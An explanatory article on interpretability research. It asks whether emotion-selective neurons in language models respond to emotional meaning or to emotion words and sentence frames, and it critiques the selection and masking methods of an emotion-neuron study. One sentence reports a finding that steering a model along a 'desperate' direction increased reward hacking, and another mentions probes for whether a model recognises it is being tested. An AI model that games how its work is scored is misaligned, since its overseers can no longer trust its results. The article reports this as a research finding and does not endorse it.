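# Do concept-selective neurons in language models respond to meaning, or to words and sentence frames?

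## What a concept-selective neuron is, and what else it could be responding to

A concept-selective neuron is a unit in a neural network that is more active on text labelled with one concept than on text labelled with others. The large language models behind chatbots contain hundreds of thousands or millions of candidate units, and several research groups have searched them for emotion-selective neurons. In *Do Large Language Models Have “Emotion Neurons”?*, for example, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) report separate groups of neurons for anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise.

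The dispute over such reports is about what the neurons respond to. A neuron that becomes active on "I am furious" may respond to the speaker's anger, to the word "furious", or to the kind of sentence in which English speakers usually report a strong feeling. Keeman (2026), in *AIPsy-Affect*, a collection of test texts for emotion research on language models, argues that the first two explanations fit the existing data equally well but lead to very different conclusions. In practice, a monitor built on a neuron that responds to the word would miss an angry message that names no emotion.

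### From text to neuron activations

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vector at each position then passes through a stack of layers. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) calls this vector the residual stream because every layer of a transformer, the standard design for language models, adds to it.

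Each layer makes two such additions. Attention gathers information from the current position and from earlier ones, and adds it to the stream at the current position. The feed-forward network then works on each position separately. Its units are the neurons in question. Write *x* for the residual stream at one token, after normalisation. Neuron *u* has a vector of input weights, *w*_in, and a vector of output weights, *w*_out. In the simplest design its activation is

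*n* = *g*(*x* · *w*_in),

where *g* is a fixed nonlinear function, and the neuron contributes *n* × *w*_out to the stream. The input weights therefore determine which pattern in the stream makes the neuron active, and the activation determines how much of the output direction the neuron adds.

Recent models such as Llama and Gemma use gated neurons. A gated neuron takes the dot product of its input *x* with each of two input weight vectors, applies Swish, another fixed nonlinear function, to one of the results, and multiplies the two: *n* = Swish(*x* · *w*_gate) × (*x* · *w*_in) (Gerstner and Schütze, 2025, *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*). A strong activation can therefore be negative, in which case the neuron subtracts its output direction. A study that counts only positive activations can overlook half of what such a neuron does.

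*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's description of its open models, reports that the 8-billion-parameter version has 32 layers with 14,336 feed-forward units each, or 458,752 neurons. The 70-billion-parameter version has 80 layers with 28,672 units each, or about 2.3 million neurons.

A neuron in a middle layer receives information about the current word combined with whatever attention has brought in from earlier tokens, so it could in principle respond to the word, its context or some mixture of the two. Attention in these models draws only on the current and earlier tokens. In "I am so furious that I could scream", the words after "furious" therefore can't affect the neuron's response at "furious".

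A neuron also has one activation for each token in a sentence, so researchers have to reduce these values to something they can compare. *Psychological Concept Neurons* (2026) uses the activation at the last token. In *Are Emotion and Rhetoric Neurons in LLM?* (2026), Zheng, Zhang and colleagues count the tokens at which the neuron's activation is above zero. If a neuron is active only at "furious", the second method would count that activation, but the first could miss it.

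### Selectivity is a difference between labelled texts

The simplest measure of a neuron's selectivity for anger is its average activation on texts labelled "anger" minus its average on texts with other labels. Other measures also use activations and labels. *Psychological Concept Neurons* ranks sentences by one unit's activation and scores how consistently the sentences with the right label rank highest.

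Some neurons will look selective by chance. If one neuron in 10,000 passed a given threshold by chance, a model with 458,752 neurons would have about 46 false positives. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (Wu, Zhao and Chen, 2026), an audit of 17 open models, measured how much this inflates results. In a representative model, d′, the gap between two averages in units of standard deviation, was about 6 for highly selective neurons on the data used to choose them, but about 2 on fresh data. Several concepts scored lower on the fresh data than made-up concepts did.

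Fresh data removes the effect of luck but not the effect of a confound, which is a property that varies together with the one under study. Suppose that 80% of the texts labelled "anger" contain the word "furious" and 5% of the other texts do. A neuron whose activation is 1 on texts with that word and 0 on all others then has a selectivity for anger of 0.80 − 0.05 = 0.75, although it doesn't respond to anger itself. Ten times as much text from the same source would give 0.75 again, with a narrower margin of error. If the word appeared in every anger text and in no other, this neuron and a true anger neuron would have the same activation on every text. No statistic computed from these texts could tell the two neurons apart, so a researcher would need different texts.

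*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021) found that many individual neurons in BERT, an early transformer, seemed to encode one simple concept when tested on one dataset, but the pattern changed on another.

### Four texts and four possible detectors

The following terms help describe what a neuron might be responding to. Emotional content is the emotion that a passage conveys about a person or situation, whatever words it uses. An emotion word, such as "furious" or "grief", names or directly describes an emotion. Cohyponyms are words that fall under the same more general term, as "anger", "fear" and "joy" fall under "emotion". A syntactic frame is a sentence pattern with open slots, such as "I am so ___ that ___".

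In ordinary writing these tend to occur together. The following texts pull them apart:

- "I am so furious that I could scream"
- "I am so tired that I could sleep"
- "She felt no anger about the delay"
- a description of a table set for two, with one plate untouched and an urn

The table comes from *Whether, Not Which* (Keeman, 2026), an experiment on emotion processing in six models. A human reader recognises grief at once, but a program that looks up words in an emotion dictionary matches only "cold", which in Keeman's version describes the coffee.

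Now imagine four neurons, each of which responds to exactly one property. They would be active as follows.

| Text | Detector of emotional content | Detector of the word "furious" | Detector of the whole emotion vocabulary | Detector of the frame "I am so ___ that ___" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I am so furious that I could scream" | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| "I am so tired that I could sleep" | no | no | no | yes |
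| "She felt no anger about the delay" | no | no | yes | no |
| Table for two, with an urn | yes | no | no | no |

All four neurons are active on the furious sentence, so an experiment that uses only such sentences and emotionless ones cannot distinguish between them. The tired sentence has the same frame without the emotion. The sentence about the delay contains the word "anger" but reports that the emotion is absent. Because "no" comes before "anger", the model has already processed the negation when it reaches the emotion word.

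Whether a neuron looks selective also depends on the comparison texts. A neuron that responds to all emotion words looks selective for anger if the other texts are neutral, but not if they are about joy or fear, because it activates just as strongly on those. A neuron that responds to a sentence frame can still look selective for anger when compared on texts about other emotions, if writers report anger in one kind of sentence and fear in another.

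For simplicity, the table's content detector responds to any emotion, while the neurons in the emotion-neuron studies are supposed to be specific. A neuron that responds only to angry content should stay inactive on the text about the table for two, which conveys grief, so its column would match the one for the word "furious". Telling the two apart requires a text that conveys anger without anger words. *AIPsy-Affect* contains many. In one, a man finds that his daughter's college fund is empty and that his brother has signed the withdrawal form. Its matched control has the same people and papers, but the balance has grown by four percent. The collection also includes vivid descriptions with no human stakes, such as a lathe cutting brass, because a neuron that responds to rich narrative detail could otherwise be mistaken for one that responds to emotion.

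Real neurons will rarely be this pure, but there is evidence for both ends of the range. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) picked out neurons in GPT-2, a small model from 2019, that track the identity of a word. It classed 67.3% of them as insensitive to which of the word's senses the text uses, and only 0.1% as selective for a sense. Wu and colleagues found a more abstract kind of tuning in neurons that respond most strongly around a particular number. In Llama, Phi and Mistral models, these neurons' response curves for numerals ("17") and number words ("seventeen") correlated at 0.59 to 0.70, against 0.30 to 0.51 for random neurons. So a neuron can respond at least partly to something beyond the token, but whether the emotion neurons do has to be tested case by case.

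### Probes, AUROC, masking and patching

Much of the evidence comes from linear probes, simple classifiers that researchers train to predict a label from a model's activations. A probe computes a weighted sum of the activations and assigns the label "anger" if the sum is high enough. Because it combines thousands of units, it can pick up a concept that no single neuron tracks. High accuracy shows that the label can be worked out from the activations, but the プrobe may be relying on which word appeared. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) notes that a probe can score well by memorising word identities. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) showed that probes beat chance even on a concept that was missing from the representation, as long as a correlated feature was present. One standard control, which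 *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) describes, is to keep every example with a given word out of the training set and test on those examples. If the word is "furious", the probe can't have memorised it, but it may have learned "angry" and "livid" and succeeded because the model's vector for "furious" lies close to theirs. Even a probe that detects meaning shows only that the information is available, and Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, stresses that the model may not use it.

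Researchers often report a probe's or a neuron's success as an AUROC, the chance that a random positive example gets a higher score than a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect result is 1.0. Three anger texts and three others make nine pairs, so if the anger text scores higher in eight of them, the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. The measure needs no cut-off point, which makes it convenient for comparing layers and models, but it doesn't show why the scores differ. A neuron that responded only to the word "furious" would score 1.0 on a test comparing sentences that contain "furious" with sentences that contain "tired". Results can also depend heavily on the choice of texts. In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Noël (2026) studied probes meant to detect whether a model recognises that it is being tested. Changing only the wording of the contrasting "ordinary use"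 prompts moved the correlation between the AUROC-based score and model size from +0.94 to −0.82.

Masking, also called ablation, goes beyond correlation by testing whether a model relies on particular neurons. Researchers set those neurons to zero, or to another fixed value, and measure how the model's performance changes. If the model gets worse at recognising anger, but not when the same number of random neurons are masked, it was relying on the chosen neurons for that task. This doesn't show what the neurons respond to, because zeroing neurons that detect the word "furious" would also hurt accuracy on a test full of sentences containing that word. It is also hard to interpret a result in which masking does no damage. Zheng and colleagues zeroed the neurons they had selected for six emotions and four rhetorical devices in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, and accuracy went up for eight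 of the ten categories. They hypothesise that other pathways may take over when the selected neurons are masked.

With activation patching, researchers copy activations from one input into the processing of another and observe how the output changes. For example, they might copy the activations at "furious" in the furious sentence to "tired" in the tired sentence, then check whether the model now labels the tired sentence as angry. If it does, the copied activations carry something that is sufficient to change the answer. That could be the word, the emotion, or both, because the source sentence contains both. The table-for-two text is a better source because it contains no emotion word, so any emotional information copied from it cannot be the identity of such a word in the text.

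### The sentiment neuron of 2017

The idea of a single unit for feeling is older than current chatbots. In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained a recurrent network only to predict the next character in 82 million Amazon product reviews. The network read one character at a time and carried forward a running state of 4,096 units. These units were parts of the network's memory, so they were not quite neurons in the feed-forward sense.

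The researchers then trained a simple classifier on the state to tell positive reviews from negative ones, with a penalty that pushes unneeded weights towards zero. OpenAI's post *Unsupervised sentiment neuron* reports that the classifier used surprisingly few units, and that one of them tracked sentiment closely. On film reviews from IMDB, a threshold on that unit alone classified 92.30% correctly, compared with 92.88% for all 4,096 units together. Fixing the unit's value at 1 made the network write favourable reviews, and fixing it at −1 made it write mostly unfavourable ones. Single neurons in today's transformers seem to have less influence over the output. When Wu and colleagues clamped one of the most concept-selective neurons, the text got worse and the concept did not appear.

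Radford and colleagues inferred from the small gap between 92.30% and 92.88% that the one unit held almost all of the network's information about sentiment. Donnelly and Roegiest (2019), in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, tested this by deleting the unit and retraining the classifier. On the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a set of sentences from film reviews, accuracy was 91.76% with all units, 88.52% with the sentiment neuron alone and 91.87% with everything except the sentiment neuron. On IMDB, deleting it lowered accuracy by about half a percentage point. They also drew 100 units at random, a thousand times, and most of these groups gave higher accuracy than the sentiment neuron. The unit was a good indicator of sentiment, but other units held much of the same information.

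In their other test, which bears directly on the difference between words and content, they added the single word "Wonderful" to the end of each test sentence. The accuracy of the classifier that used the network's final state fell from 91.76% to 52.17% on the Treebank, close to guessing. Adding "Terrible" instead lowered it to 72.16%. These figures are for the whole final state, of which the sentiment neuron is one part. Adding "Wonderful" makes a sentence slightly more positive, but hardly enough to reverse a scathing one. On the much longer IMDB reviews, one extra word made little difference, but ten extra words lowered accuracy to 50.30%. When the classifier used the state averaged over the whole text, it still scored 89.13% on the Treebank with "Wonderful" added.

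Both versions of the classifier misclassified some reviews. Donnelly and Roegiest read a selection of these and found opinions that the reviewers had only implied. For example, one reviewer described a film as the work of Orwell, Kafka, George Lucas and a few others put through a blender.

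## The claim that language models contain emotion neurons

The sentiment neuron of 2017 tracked only whether a review was positive or negative. Lee and colleagues extended the idea to models built for chat and to the six emotions that the psychologist Paul Ekman lists as basic, and they conclude that emotion neurons exist. They searched two versions of Meta's Llama 3.1, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, for neurons specific to each emotion, then masked the neurons they found. The most striking result came from the smaller model, where masking the disgust neurons reduced accuracy on dialogues labelled "disgust" from 96.11% to 37.22%.

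In an earlier study, *Language-Specific Representation of Emotion-Concept Knowledge Causally Supports Emotion Inference*, Li, Su and colleagues (2023) searched for neurons in RoBERTa that track attributes of emotions, such as how pleasant they are. RoBERTa is an older model trained to fill in missing words. People rated 27 emotions on 14 such attributes. The researchers also trained 27 prompts, one for each emotion, that made RoBERTa answer whether a Reddit comment expressed that emotion. The prompts consisted of artificial tokens, so they didn't need to contain emotion words. The researchers then fed each prompt into the model without a comment and recorded the value of each of 36,864 neurons. They counted a neuron as related to pleasantness if its values were similar for emotions that people had rated as similarly pleasant, and different for the rest.

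Li and colleagues zeroed between 1,500 and 6,000 of the neurons most closely related to an attribute. For 12 of the 14 attributes, this hurt accuracy more than zeroing the same number of random neurons did. The effect was largest at 4,000 neurons, about 11% of those they examined. Lee and colleagues make a much more specific claim, since the disgust neurons they masked make up about 0.35% of the 8-billion-parameter model's feed-forward neurons.

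### Six emotions on every topic

Public collections of conversations often mix several emotions in one dialogue, so Lee and colleagues had other language models write new ones. They started with 315 topics and asked GPT-4o for an alternative to each ("Los Angeles" might replace "New York", for example), repeatedly doubling the list until it held 5,040. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash then wrote ten dialogues per topic for each of the six emotions, 302,400 in total. The researchers prompted it for a natural exchange between two characters that would "vividly convey" the emotion throughout.

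GPT-4o mini, Claude 3 Haiku and, again, Gemini 1.5 Flash then guessed the emotion of every dialogue. The researchers kept a dialogue if at least two of the three guesses matched the emotion in the original prompt. They report that this removed 8,685 dialogues and left 293,715. They used 95% of these to find neurons and held back 5% to test the effect of masking.

A strength of this design is that every topic appears with all six emotions, so a neuron that responds to talk about New York can't look selective for anger merely because angry people mention New York more often. Collections of real conversations rarely have this balance.

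The design gives no similar protection against emotion words. A writer asked for a vivid emotion may well name it, and Lee and colleagues describe their data as containing "explicit emotion expressions". The filter removed dialogues that the language models used as judges misread, which probably included some of the subtler ones. But it removed only 2.9% of the dialogues, and one of the three judges was the model that had written them.

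The counts for the individual emotions also raise a question about the labels. Lee and colleagues list 55,054 dialogues for happiness, 51,549 for sadness and 38,709 for surprise, but Gemini wrote only 50,400 for each emotion. A filter that only removes dialogues could not have left 55,054 for happiness, and it could not have removed 11,691 from surprise if it removed 8,685 in total. The most likely explanation is that the counts follow the judges' labels and the judges labeled many of the surprise dialogues as happiness. Lee and colleagues don't say which labels they used to find the neurons. If they used the judges' labels, a "happiness neuron" is partly a neuron for what other language models label as happiness.

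### Choosing neurons by entropy

Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024) developed the selection method in *Language-Specific Neurons* to find neurons specific to French, Chinese and other languages. Lee and colleagues apply it to emotions in three steps.

The first step measures how often a neuron is active. For neuron *u* and emotion *e*, let *f*(*u*, *e*) be the number of tokens in dialogues with label *e* at which the neuron's activation is above zero, and let *T*(*e*) be the total number of tokens in those dialogues. The activation probability is

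*P*(*u*, *e*) = *f*(*u*, *e*) / *T*(*e*).

Some neurons are active far more often than others, so the second step divides each of a neuron's six probabilities by their sum. The results, which add up to 1, are the neuron's profile across the emotions:

*P̂*(*u*, *e*) = *P*(*u*, *e*) / Σ *P*(*u*, *e*′).

The third step computes the entropy of this profile, a standard measure of how evenly a distribution is spread:

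*H*(*u*) = −Σ *P̂*(*u*, *e*) log *P̂*(*u*, *e*).

Entropy is 0 if all of a neuron's activity falls on one emotion. It reaches its maximum, log 6 or about 1.79, if the neuron is equally active on all six. Lee and colleagues keep the 1% of neurons with the lowest entropy.

For example, a neuron might be active at 5% of the tokens in disgust dialogues and at 0.2% of the tokens in each of the other five groups. Its probabilities are 0.05 and five times 0.002, which add up to 0.06. Dividing each probability by this sum gives disgust a share of 0.833 and each of the other emotions a share of 0.033. The disgust term contributes 0.152 to the entropy and the other five contribute 0.113 each, for a total of about 0.72. This is well below 1.79, so the neuron looks like a good candidate for a disgust neuron.

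A few other hypothetical neurons show how the formula behaves.

| How often the neuron is active | Entropy |
|---|---|
| 5% of disgust tokens, 0.2% of tokens for each other emotion | 0.72 |
| 0.05% of disgust tokens, 0.002% of tokens for each other emotion | 0.72 |
| 5% of anger tokens, 5% of disgust tokens, never for other emotions | 0.69 |
| A single token in the whole collection | 0 |
| 55% of anger tokens, 45% of tokens for each other emotion | 1.789 |
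| Equally often for all six emotions | 1.792 |

The neuron that responds to both anger and disgust has a lower entropy than the one that mostly responds to disgust. So the rule can rank a neuron that responds to two emotions above one that responds mostly to one. It does exclude any neuron that is equally active on all six emotions. The neuron that is active at a single token gets the lowest possible entropy, although one activation isn't evidence that it responds to an emotion.

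Tang and colleagues exclude nearly silent neurons by requiring a minimum level of activity. They set it at the 95th percentile of all activation probabilities, which is 0.515 in the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, so a neuron had to be active at more than half of the tokens in at least one language. Lee and colleagues mention neurons "above a certain threshold" but don't state the threshold or how they applied it.

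The missing threshold matters for the dispute about words and meaning. A neuron for French can plausibly be active at most tokens of a French text, since each token is recognizably part of a French text. But an angry dialogue in English consists largely of tokens such as "the", "you" and commas, which happy dialogues also contain. A neuron that responded only to words like "furious" would be active at a few percent of the tokens at most. A threshold near one half would exclude it and select only neurons that are active across most of the dialogue. With a low threshold or none, neurons that respond to a handful of words would easily qualify.

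A strict threshold would cause a different problem. Most neurons that are active on more than half of all angry tokens are probably also active on some happy ones. The 1% of neurons with the lowest entropy might then include neurons like the one in the table with rates of 55% and 45%, which is barely selective. Lee and colleagues report how many neurons they selected but not how low the entropies were, so their figures don't rule out either possibility.

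Their formula also doesn't define "active" for a gated neuron. It describes a neuron with a single linear input, whereas neurons in Llama multiply two. Tang and colleagues count a gated neuron as active if the gate's output is above zero, so a neuron can count as active even when its activation is negative. Both studies also count barely active and strongly active neurons equally.

### How many neurons, and for how many emotions

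In the 8-billion-parameter model, Lee and colleagues report 1,882 neurons for anger, 1,629 for fear, 1,598 for disgust, 1,570 for sadness, 1,320 for happiness and 1,070 for surprise. In the 70-billion-parameter model, they report the most for sadness (8,314), followed by anger (7,910), and again the fewest for surprise (4,976).

The six counts for the smaller model add up to 9,069, but 1% of its 458,752 neurons is only about 4,588. The paper doesn't explain the difference. Probably many neurons were counted under several emotions, about two each on average. Similarly, Tang and colleagues selected about 23,000 neurons in Llama 2, but their counts for seven languages add up to 34,527. They attribute the difference to neurons that several languages share. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025), which uses the same method, notes that a shared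 neuron still counts as specific to each of its languages.

Lee and colleagues' overlap figures fit this inference. Anger and disgust neurons overlap by about 48% in the smaller model and 43% in the larger one, while happiness neurons overlap with either group by only 4% to 8%. The researchers give no formula for overlap. In the smaller model, anger and disgust share about 1,130 neurons if overlap means the shared neurons divided by all neurons in either group, or about 770 if it means the shared neurons divided by the size of the smaller group.

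Lee and colleagues suggest that anger and disgust share a negative signal. But angry and disgusted characters use many of the same words, such as "unacceptable", so we would also expect the overlap if the neurons responded to vocabulary. Tang and colleagues, who developed the method, found a comparable overlap of about 25% between Chinese and Japanese neurons, and they suggest this is because the two languages share written characters.

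The location of the neurons is harder to interpret. In the smaller model, emotion neurons are rare in the first layers, become common in the middle and then decline, apart from a slight rise near the end. Lee and colleagues take this as a sign that the middle layers combine emotion with context. But in the larger model, emotion neurons are already common in the earliest layers. Attention has had few layers in which to bring in context by then, so the neurons' selectivity more likely comes from the current word.

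Zheng and colleagues studied the same 8-billion-parameter model with a very similar method and a different collection of dialogues, but found emotion neurons in different places. The neurons were rare throughout the first 25 of the 32 layers and most common in the top layers. The different dialogues may explain this, but so may the formula. As printed, their formula omits the division that turns the six probabilities into shares. Without that division, the disgust neuron from the worked example would score 0.21, while a neuron active at one token in 10,000 for every emotion would score about 0.006. The second neuron would rank as the better emotion neuron even though it is not selective at all.

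### Masking the selected neurons

To test whether the models use these neurons, Lee and colleagues asked each model to label dialogues with one of the six emotions, first with the model intact and then with one emotion's neurons masked.

The smaller model's drop in accuracy on disgust is far too large to be sampling error. If the held-out dialogues are spread about evenly across emotions, each emotion has roughly 2,400, and the margin of error is about two percentage points. Masking 1,598 of the model's 458,752 neurons removed most of its accuracy on disgust. In the 70-billion-parameter model, masking the surprise neurons lowered accuracy on surprise from 93.17% to 73.83%.

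Lee and colleagues also varied the masked layers and the masking ratio in the larger model. Masking surprise neurons lowered accuracy by 4.15 points in the bottom layers alone, 10.46 in the middle layers alone, and 20.75 across all layers. The masking ratio seems to be the share of all neurons that the rule selects, because a ratio of 1% lowered accuracy for surprise about as much as masking the whole group. Raising the ratio to 5% lowered it by only another point or two. This supports the entropy ranking, since the neurons that matter most for surprise were already among the first 1%. For anger, the same increase took the drop from about 2 points to between 4 and 5.

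For other emotions, masking had little or no effect. In the smaller model, masking the happiness neurons hardly changed accuracy on happiness, and masking the anger neurons slightly improved accuracy on anger. Accuracy on disgust collapsed in the smaller model but stayed almost the same in the larger one.

Lee and colleagues attribute the weak results to compensation, in which other neurons take over when one group is masked. They warn that an unchanged score does not show that a model has no neurons for that emotion. This is a fair point, and earlier work on the sentiment neuron found that kind of redundancy. But if a drop in accuracy confirms that emotion neurons exist and an unchanged score indicates compensation, no result of this experiment could count against the claim. Compensation would need its own evidence, such as a measurement showing that specific other neurons contribute more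 once the first group is masked.

Both models mostly mistook disgust for anger when their disgust neurons were masked, and anger for disgust when their anger neurons were masked. They confused happiness and surprise in the same way, but rarely confused positive emotions with negative ones. So the masked models could still identify a dialogue as unpleasant, but had trouble choosing between two unpleasant labels.

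The model could lose that distinction in two ways. It may no longer recognise what makes the dialogue disgusted, or it may still recognise it but be less likely to answer "disgust". Accuracy on disgust dialogues can't separate these, because a model that answered "anger" whenever it was in doubt would also fail on most of them. Separating them would require counting how often the masked model answers "disgust" when the dialogue is about something else. Lee and colleagues report that masking surprise neurons slightly raised accuracy on happiness, which is what a general shift from answering "surprise" to answering "happiness" would produce.

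Later masking studies have not consistently reproduced the effect. When Zheng and colleagues zeroed the disgust neurons they had identified in the same 8-billion-parameter model, accuracy on disgust rose by 3.47 points. But *Discovering and Causally Validating Emotion-Sensitive Neurons* (2026) found that in models that process speech, masking one emotion's neurons hurt recognition of that emotion much more than recognition of the others.

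### Two missing baselines

A rule that keeps the 1% of neurons with the lowest entropy will always return neurons. In the smaller Llama model, it would return about 4,588 even if the emotion labels had been assigned at random or the model had never been trained. Lee and colleagues treat the groups they found as confirmation that emotion neurons exist, but the number of neurons can't confirm this, because choosing 1% fixed it in advance.

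Lee and colleagues don't report a shuffled-label baseline, which would involve randomly reassigning the emotion labels among the dialogues and running the same search again. If the real labels produce much lower entropies than the shuffled ones, the selectivity isn't due to chance.

Neurons that are active often would probably pass this test. Suppose a neuron has no preference among the six emotions and is active at *n* independent tokens. Its measured entropy will fall short of the maximum by about 5/(2*n*) on average, by chance. With 1,000 activations, the shortfall is 0.0025, far smaller than the gap between 1.79 and 0.72. Activations within a dialogue aren't independent, so the true figure is higher, but the collection contains almost 300,000 dialogues. Neurons that are active only a few times could have low entropy by chance, and whether the search included them depends on the threshold,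 which Lee and colleagues don't state.

They also report no random-masking baseline, although both Li and colleagues and Tang and colleagues included one. Tang and colleagues' figures show why it is useful. They had GPT-4 rate the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2's answers to Chinese questions from 1 to 10. The intact model scored 4.30, compared with 4.18 when randomly chosen neurons were switched off and 2.46 when the Chinese neurons were switched off.

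As a partial control, Lee and colleagues measured accuracy on each emotion while masking the neurons of every other emotion. The groups of neurons are broadly similar in size, but they are not independent, because they overlap by up to 48%, and they were all selected in the same way. A better control would mask random neurons from the same layers with similar overall activity.

Such a control seems unlikely to account for the 59-point loss for disgust, given how little effect random masking had in Tang and colleagues' experiment. It could well change the interpretation of small effects, such as the larger model's 2.44-point loss on fear.

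Neither baseline would show what the neurons respond to. Neurons that detect words such as "revolting" would pass both if the disgust dialogues use those words more often than the others. The held-out dialogues don't help, because they come from the same prompts and model as the rest and presumably use the same vocabulary.

### Who warned about cohyponyms and sentence frames

In the introduction to *Whether, Not Which*, Keeman writes that Lee and colleagues themselves note "in their discussion" that the neurons may respond to cohyponyms or syntactic frames instead of emotional content. Keeman later describes that discussion section as, in effect, the research question of *Whether, Not Which*. Keeman cites the version published in the conference's *Findings* volume in 2025.

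That version contains no such warning. It has no discussion section, only a conclusion, a limitations section and appendices after the results. The terms "cohyponym" and "syntactic frame" don't occur anywhere. Lee and colleagues name two limitations, neither of which concerns vocabulary or sentence structure. They studied only six emotions, leaving out others such as jealousy, embarrassment and relief, and they used only text, without tone of voice, facial expressions or gestures.

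The objection should therefore be credited to Keeman, not presented as a concession by Lee and colleagues. It is just as strong either way, because it rests on how Lee and colleagues built their dialogues. Keeman's experiments use texts without emotion words, but they don't settle the objection for these neurons because they examine the activations of whole layers rather than the neurons that Lee and colleagues selected.

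## The rival explanation from emotion words and their cohyponyms

According to the lexical explanation, the neurons that Lee and colleagues selected respond to the vocabulary of emotional text, not to the emotion it conveys. The model could still recognise emotions using other neurons. For example, Llama could infer grief from a description of a table set for two, even if its 1,598 "disgust neurons" respond to words such as "revolting".

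### Why word detectors would pass the tests

People who write about anger tend to use anger words, so texts labelled "anger" contain more of them than texts labelled "happiness". Keeman lists the collections used in recent studies of emotion in language models, including descriptions of personal events, online comments, synthetic stories and acted speech, and points out that all of them mark the emotion with words. SuperEmotion, a large merged collection, uses six categories that were chosen partly because they come from everyday emotion terms. Lee and colleagues' dialogues also contain explicit emotion expressions, but Lee and colleagues don't report how often emotion words occur in them.

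The selection rule favours neurons whose activity is concentrated on one emotion's tokens. Suppose that anger words make up 2% of the tokens in anger dialogues and 0.1% of the tokens in each of the other five groups. A neuron that is active only on those words has 80% of its profile on anger and an entropy of about 0.82. A neuron that responds to angry content might be active on 60% of the tokens in anger dialogues, 10% in disgust dialogues, because disgusted characters are often angry too, and 5% in each of the other four groups. Its entropy is about 1.16, so the rule ranks the word detector higher. Only a strict activity threshold would prevent this, and Lee and colleagues may or may not have used one.

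The last step is masking, but zeroing word detectors would also lower accuracy on dialogues that contain the words they detect. Other interventions have the same weakness. Zheng and colleagues found that zeroing emotion neurons usually raised accuracy, so they developed an "adaptive" method instead. They rank neurons by the difference between their average activation on sentences with the target label and on other sentences, then weaken the top 10% without zeroing them. If accuracy on a set of development texts doesn't fall, they strengthen the masking. With this method, accuracy fell for all six emotions, by 7.85 to 14.26 percentage points. Some fall is to be expected because the procedure searches for settings that lower accuracy, and ranking by activation difference would select word detectors as readily as the entropy rule does. The method also lowered accuracy on a second dataset, by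 6.37 to 12.39 points. This helps rule out effects specific to one dataset's topics or style, but it doesn't rule out word detectors, since words like "furious" express anger in both datasets.

Keeman raises the same problem about a study by Sofroniew and colleagues, who added a direction for "desperate" to a model's activations. This increased reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how its work is scored. The direction may represent desperation, words related to "desperate", or both. Sofroniew and colleagues caution that probes built from synthetic emotion stories may be biased towards explicit expressions of emotion.

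Word detectors would produce the same results, so these results don't count against the lexical explanation, though they also don't show that the emotion neurons are word detectors.

### One word, a set of synonyms or a whole vocabulary

The lexical explanation has three versions, which differ in how many words activate the neuron. The versions make different predictions about selectivity and about overlap between the neurons for different emotions.

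| The neuron responds to | Example | Selective for one emotion? | Overlap between emotions |
|---|---|---|---|
| One word | "furious" | Yes, if the word occurs mainly with that emotion | Low, except for words that suit two emotions |
| The near-synonyms of one emotion | "furious", "livid", "enraged" | Yes | Moderate where two emotions share words |
| The whole emotion vocabulary | "furious", "grief", "delighted" | No, only compared with neutral text | Almost complete |

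The broadest version can't easily explain the neurons that Lee and colleagues found. If emotion words are equally common in all six groups of dialogues, a neuron that responds to all of them has the maximum entropy of 1.79. Even if the words were twice as common in anger dialogues as in the others, the neuron's entropy would be 1.75, and it would almost certainly not be selected under the rule. Masking such neurons should also make all six emotions harder to recognise, but masking the disgust neurons in the smaller model mainly made it label disgusted dialogues as angry. The broadest version is a more serious problem for studies that compare emotional text with neutral text.

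An intermediate possibility is a neuron that responds to the words for several unpleasant emotions. If it were equally active in anger, disgust, fear and sadness dialogues and inactive in the other two groups, its entropy would be log 4, or about 1.39. Such neurons would fit the overlaps that Lee and colleagues report, which are large between anger and disgust and between fear and sadness, but small between happiness and either anger or disgust.

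However, a neuron that responds to unpleasant content would produce the same pattern. Each lexical explanation has a counterpart based on content, since a neuron could respond to anger, to any unpleasant emotion, or to emotion in general. The overlap figures therefore indicate how broadly the neurons respond, but not whether they respond to words or to their meanings.

Telling a one-word neuron from a synonym neuron is easier. In *AIPsy-Affect*, Keeman bars rage texts from using words such as "furious", "outraged", "livid", "enraged", "seething", "incensed" and "fuming". A researcher could measure a neuron's activation on each of these words separately. A neuron that responded to only one of them probably wouldn't represent anger. If it responded to all seven, it might represent anger, or its response might reflect the similar contexts in which these words occur.

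### Why "happy" and "sad" are hard to separate

Language models learn from the contexts in which words appear. This makes cohyponyms a problem, because words with different meanings can appear in nearly identical contexts. *A Hybrid Protocol for Large-Scale Semantic Dataset Generation in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) gives the example of "the water is hot" and "the water is cold", and explains that standard models therefore place "hot" and "cold" close together. *Integrating Distributional Lexical Contrast into Word Embeddings for Antonym-Synonym Distinction* (2016) attributes the difficulty to the fact that a writer can usually replace a word with its opposite as easily as with its synonym. *Revisiting Additive Compositionality* (2021) applies the point to "hate" and "love", which are opposites but both concern emotion.

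"Happy" and "sad" are opposites as well as cohyponyms, while "anger" and "fear" are only cohyponyms. Most of this research concerns opposites, but the same reasoning applies to both pairs, since "anger" and "fear" both fit in "She was shaking with ___".

As a simplified example, suppose a model represents words with two numbers, one for how strongly the word belongs to the emotion vocabulary and one for how pleasant it is. "Happy" is (1, 0.3) and "sad" is (1, −0.3). Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction and 0 for vectors at right angles, is (1 − 0.09) / (1 + 0.09), or about 0.83, even though their pleasantness values have opposite signs. A neuron with input weights (1, 0) receives the same input, 1, from both words. A neuron with input weights (0, 1) receives 0.3 from "happy" and −0.3 from "sad", so it can distinguish them. High similarity thus makes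 it easy for a neuron to respond to the whole category, but doesn't guarantee that it will.

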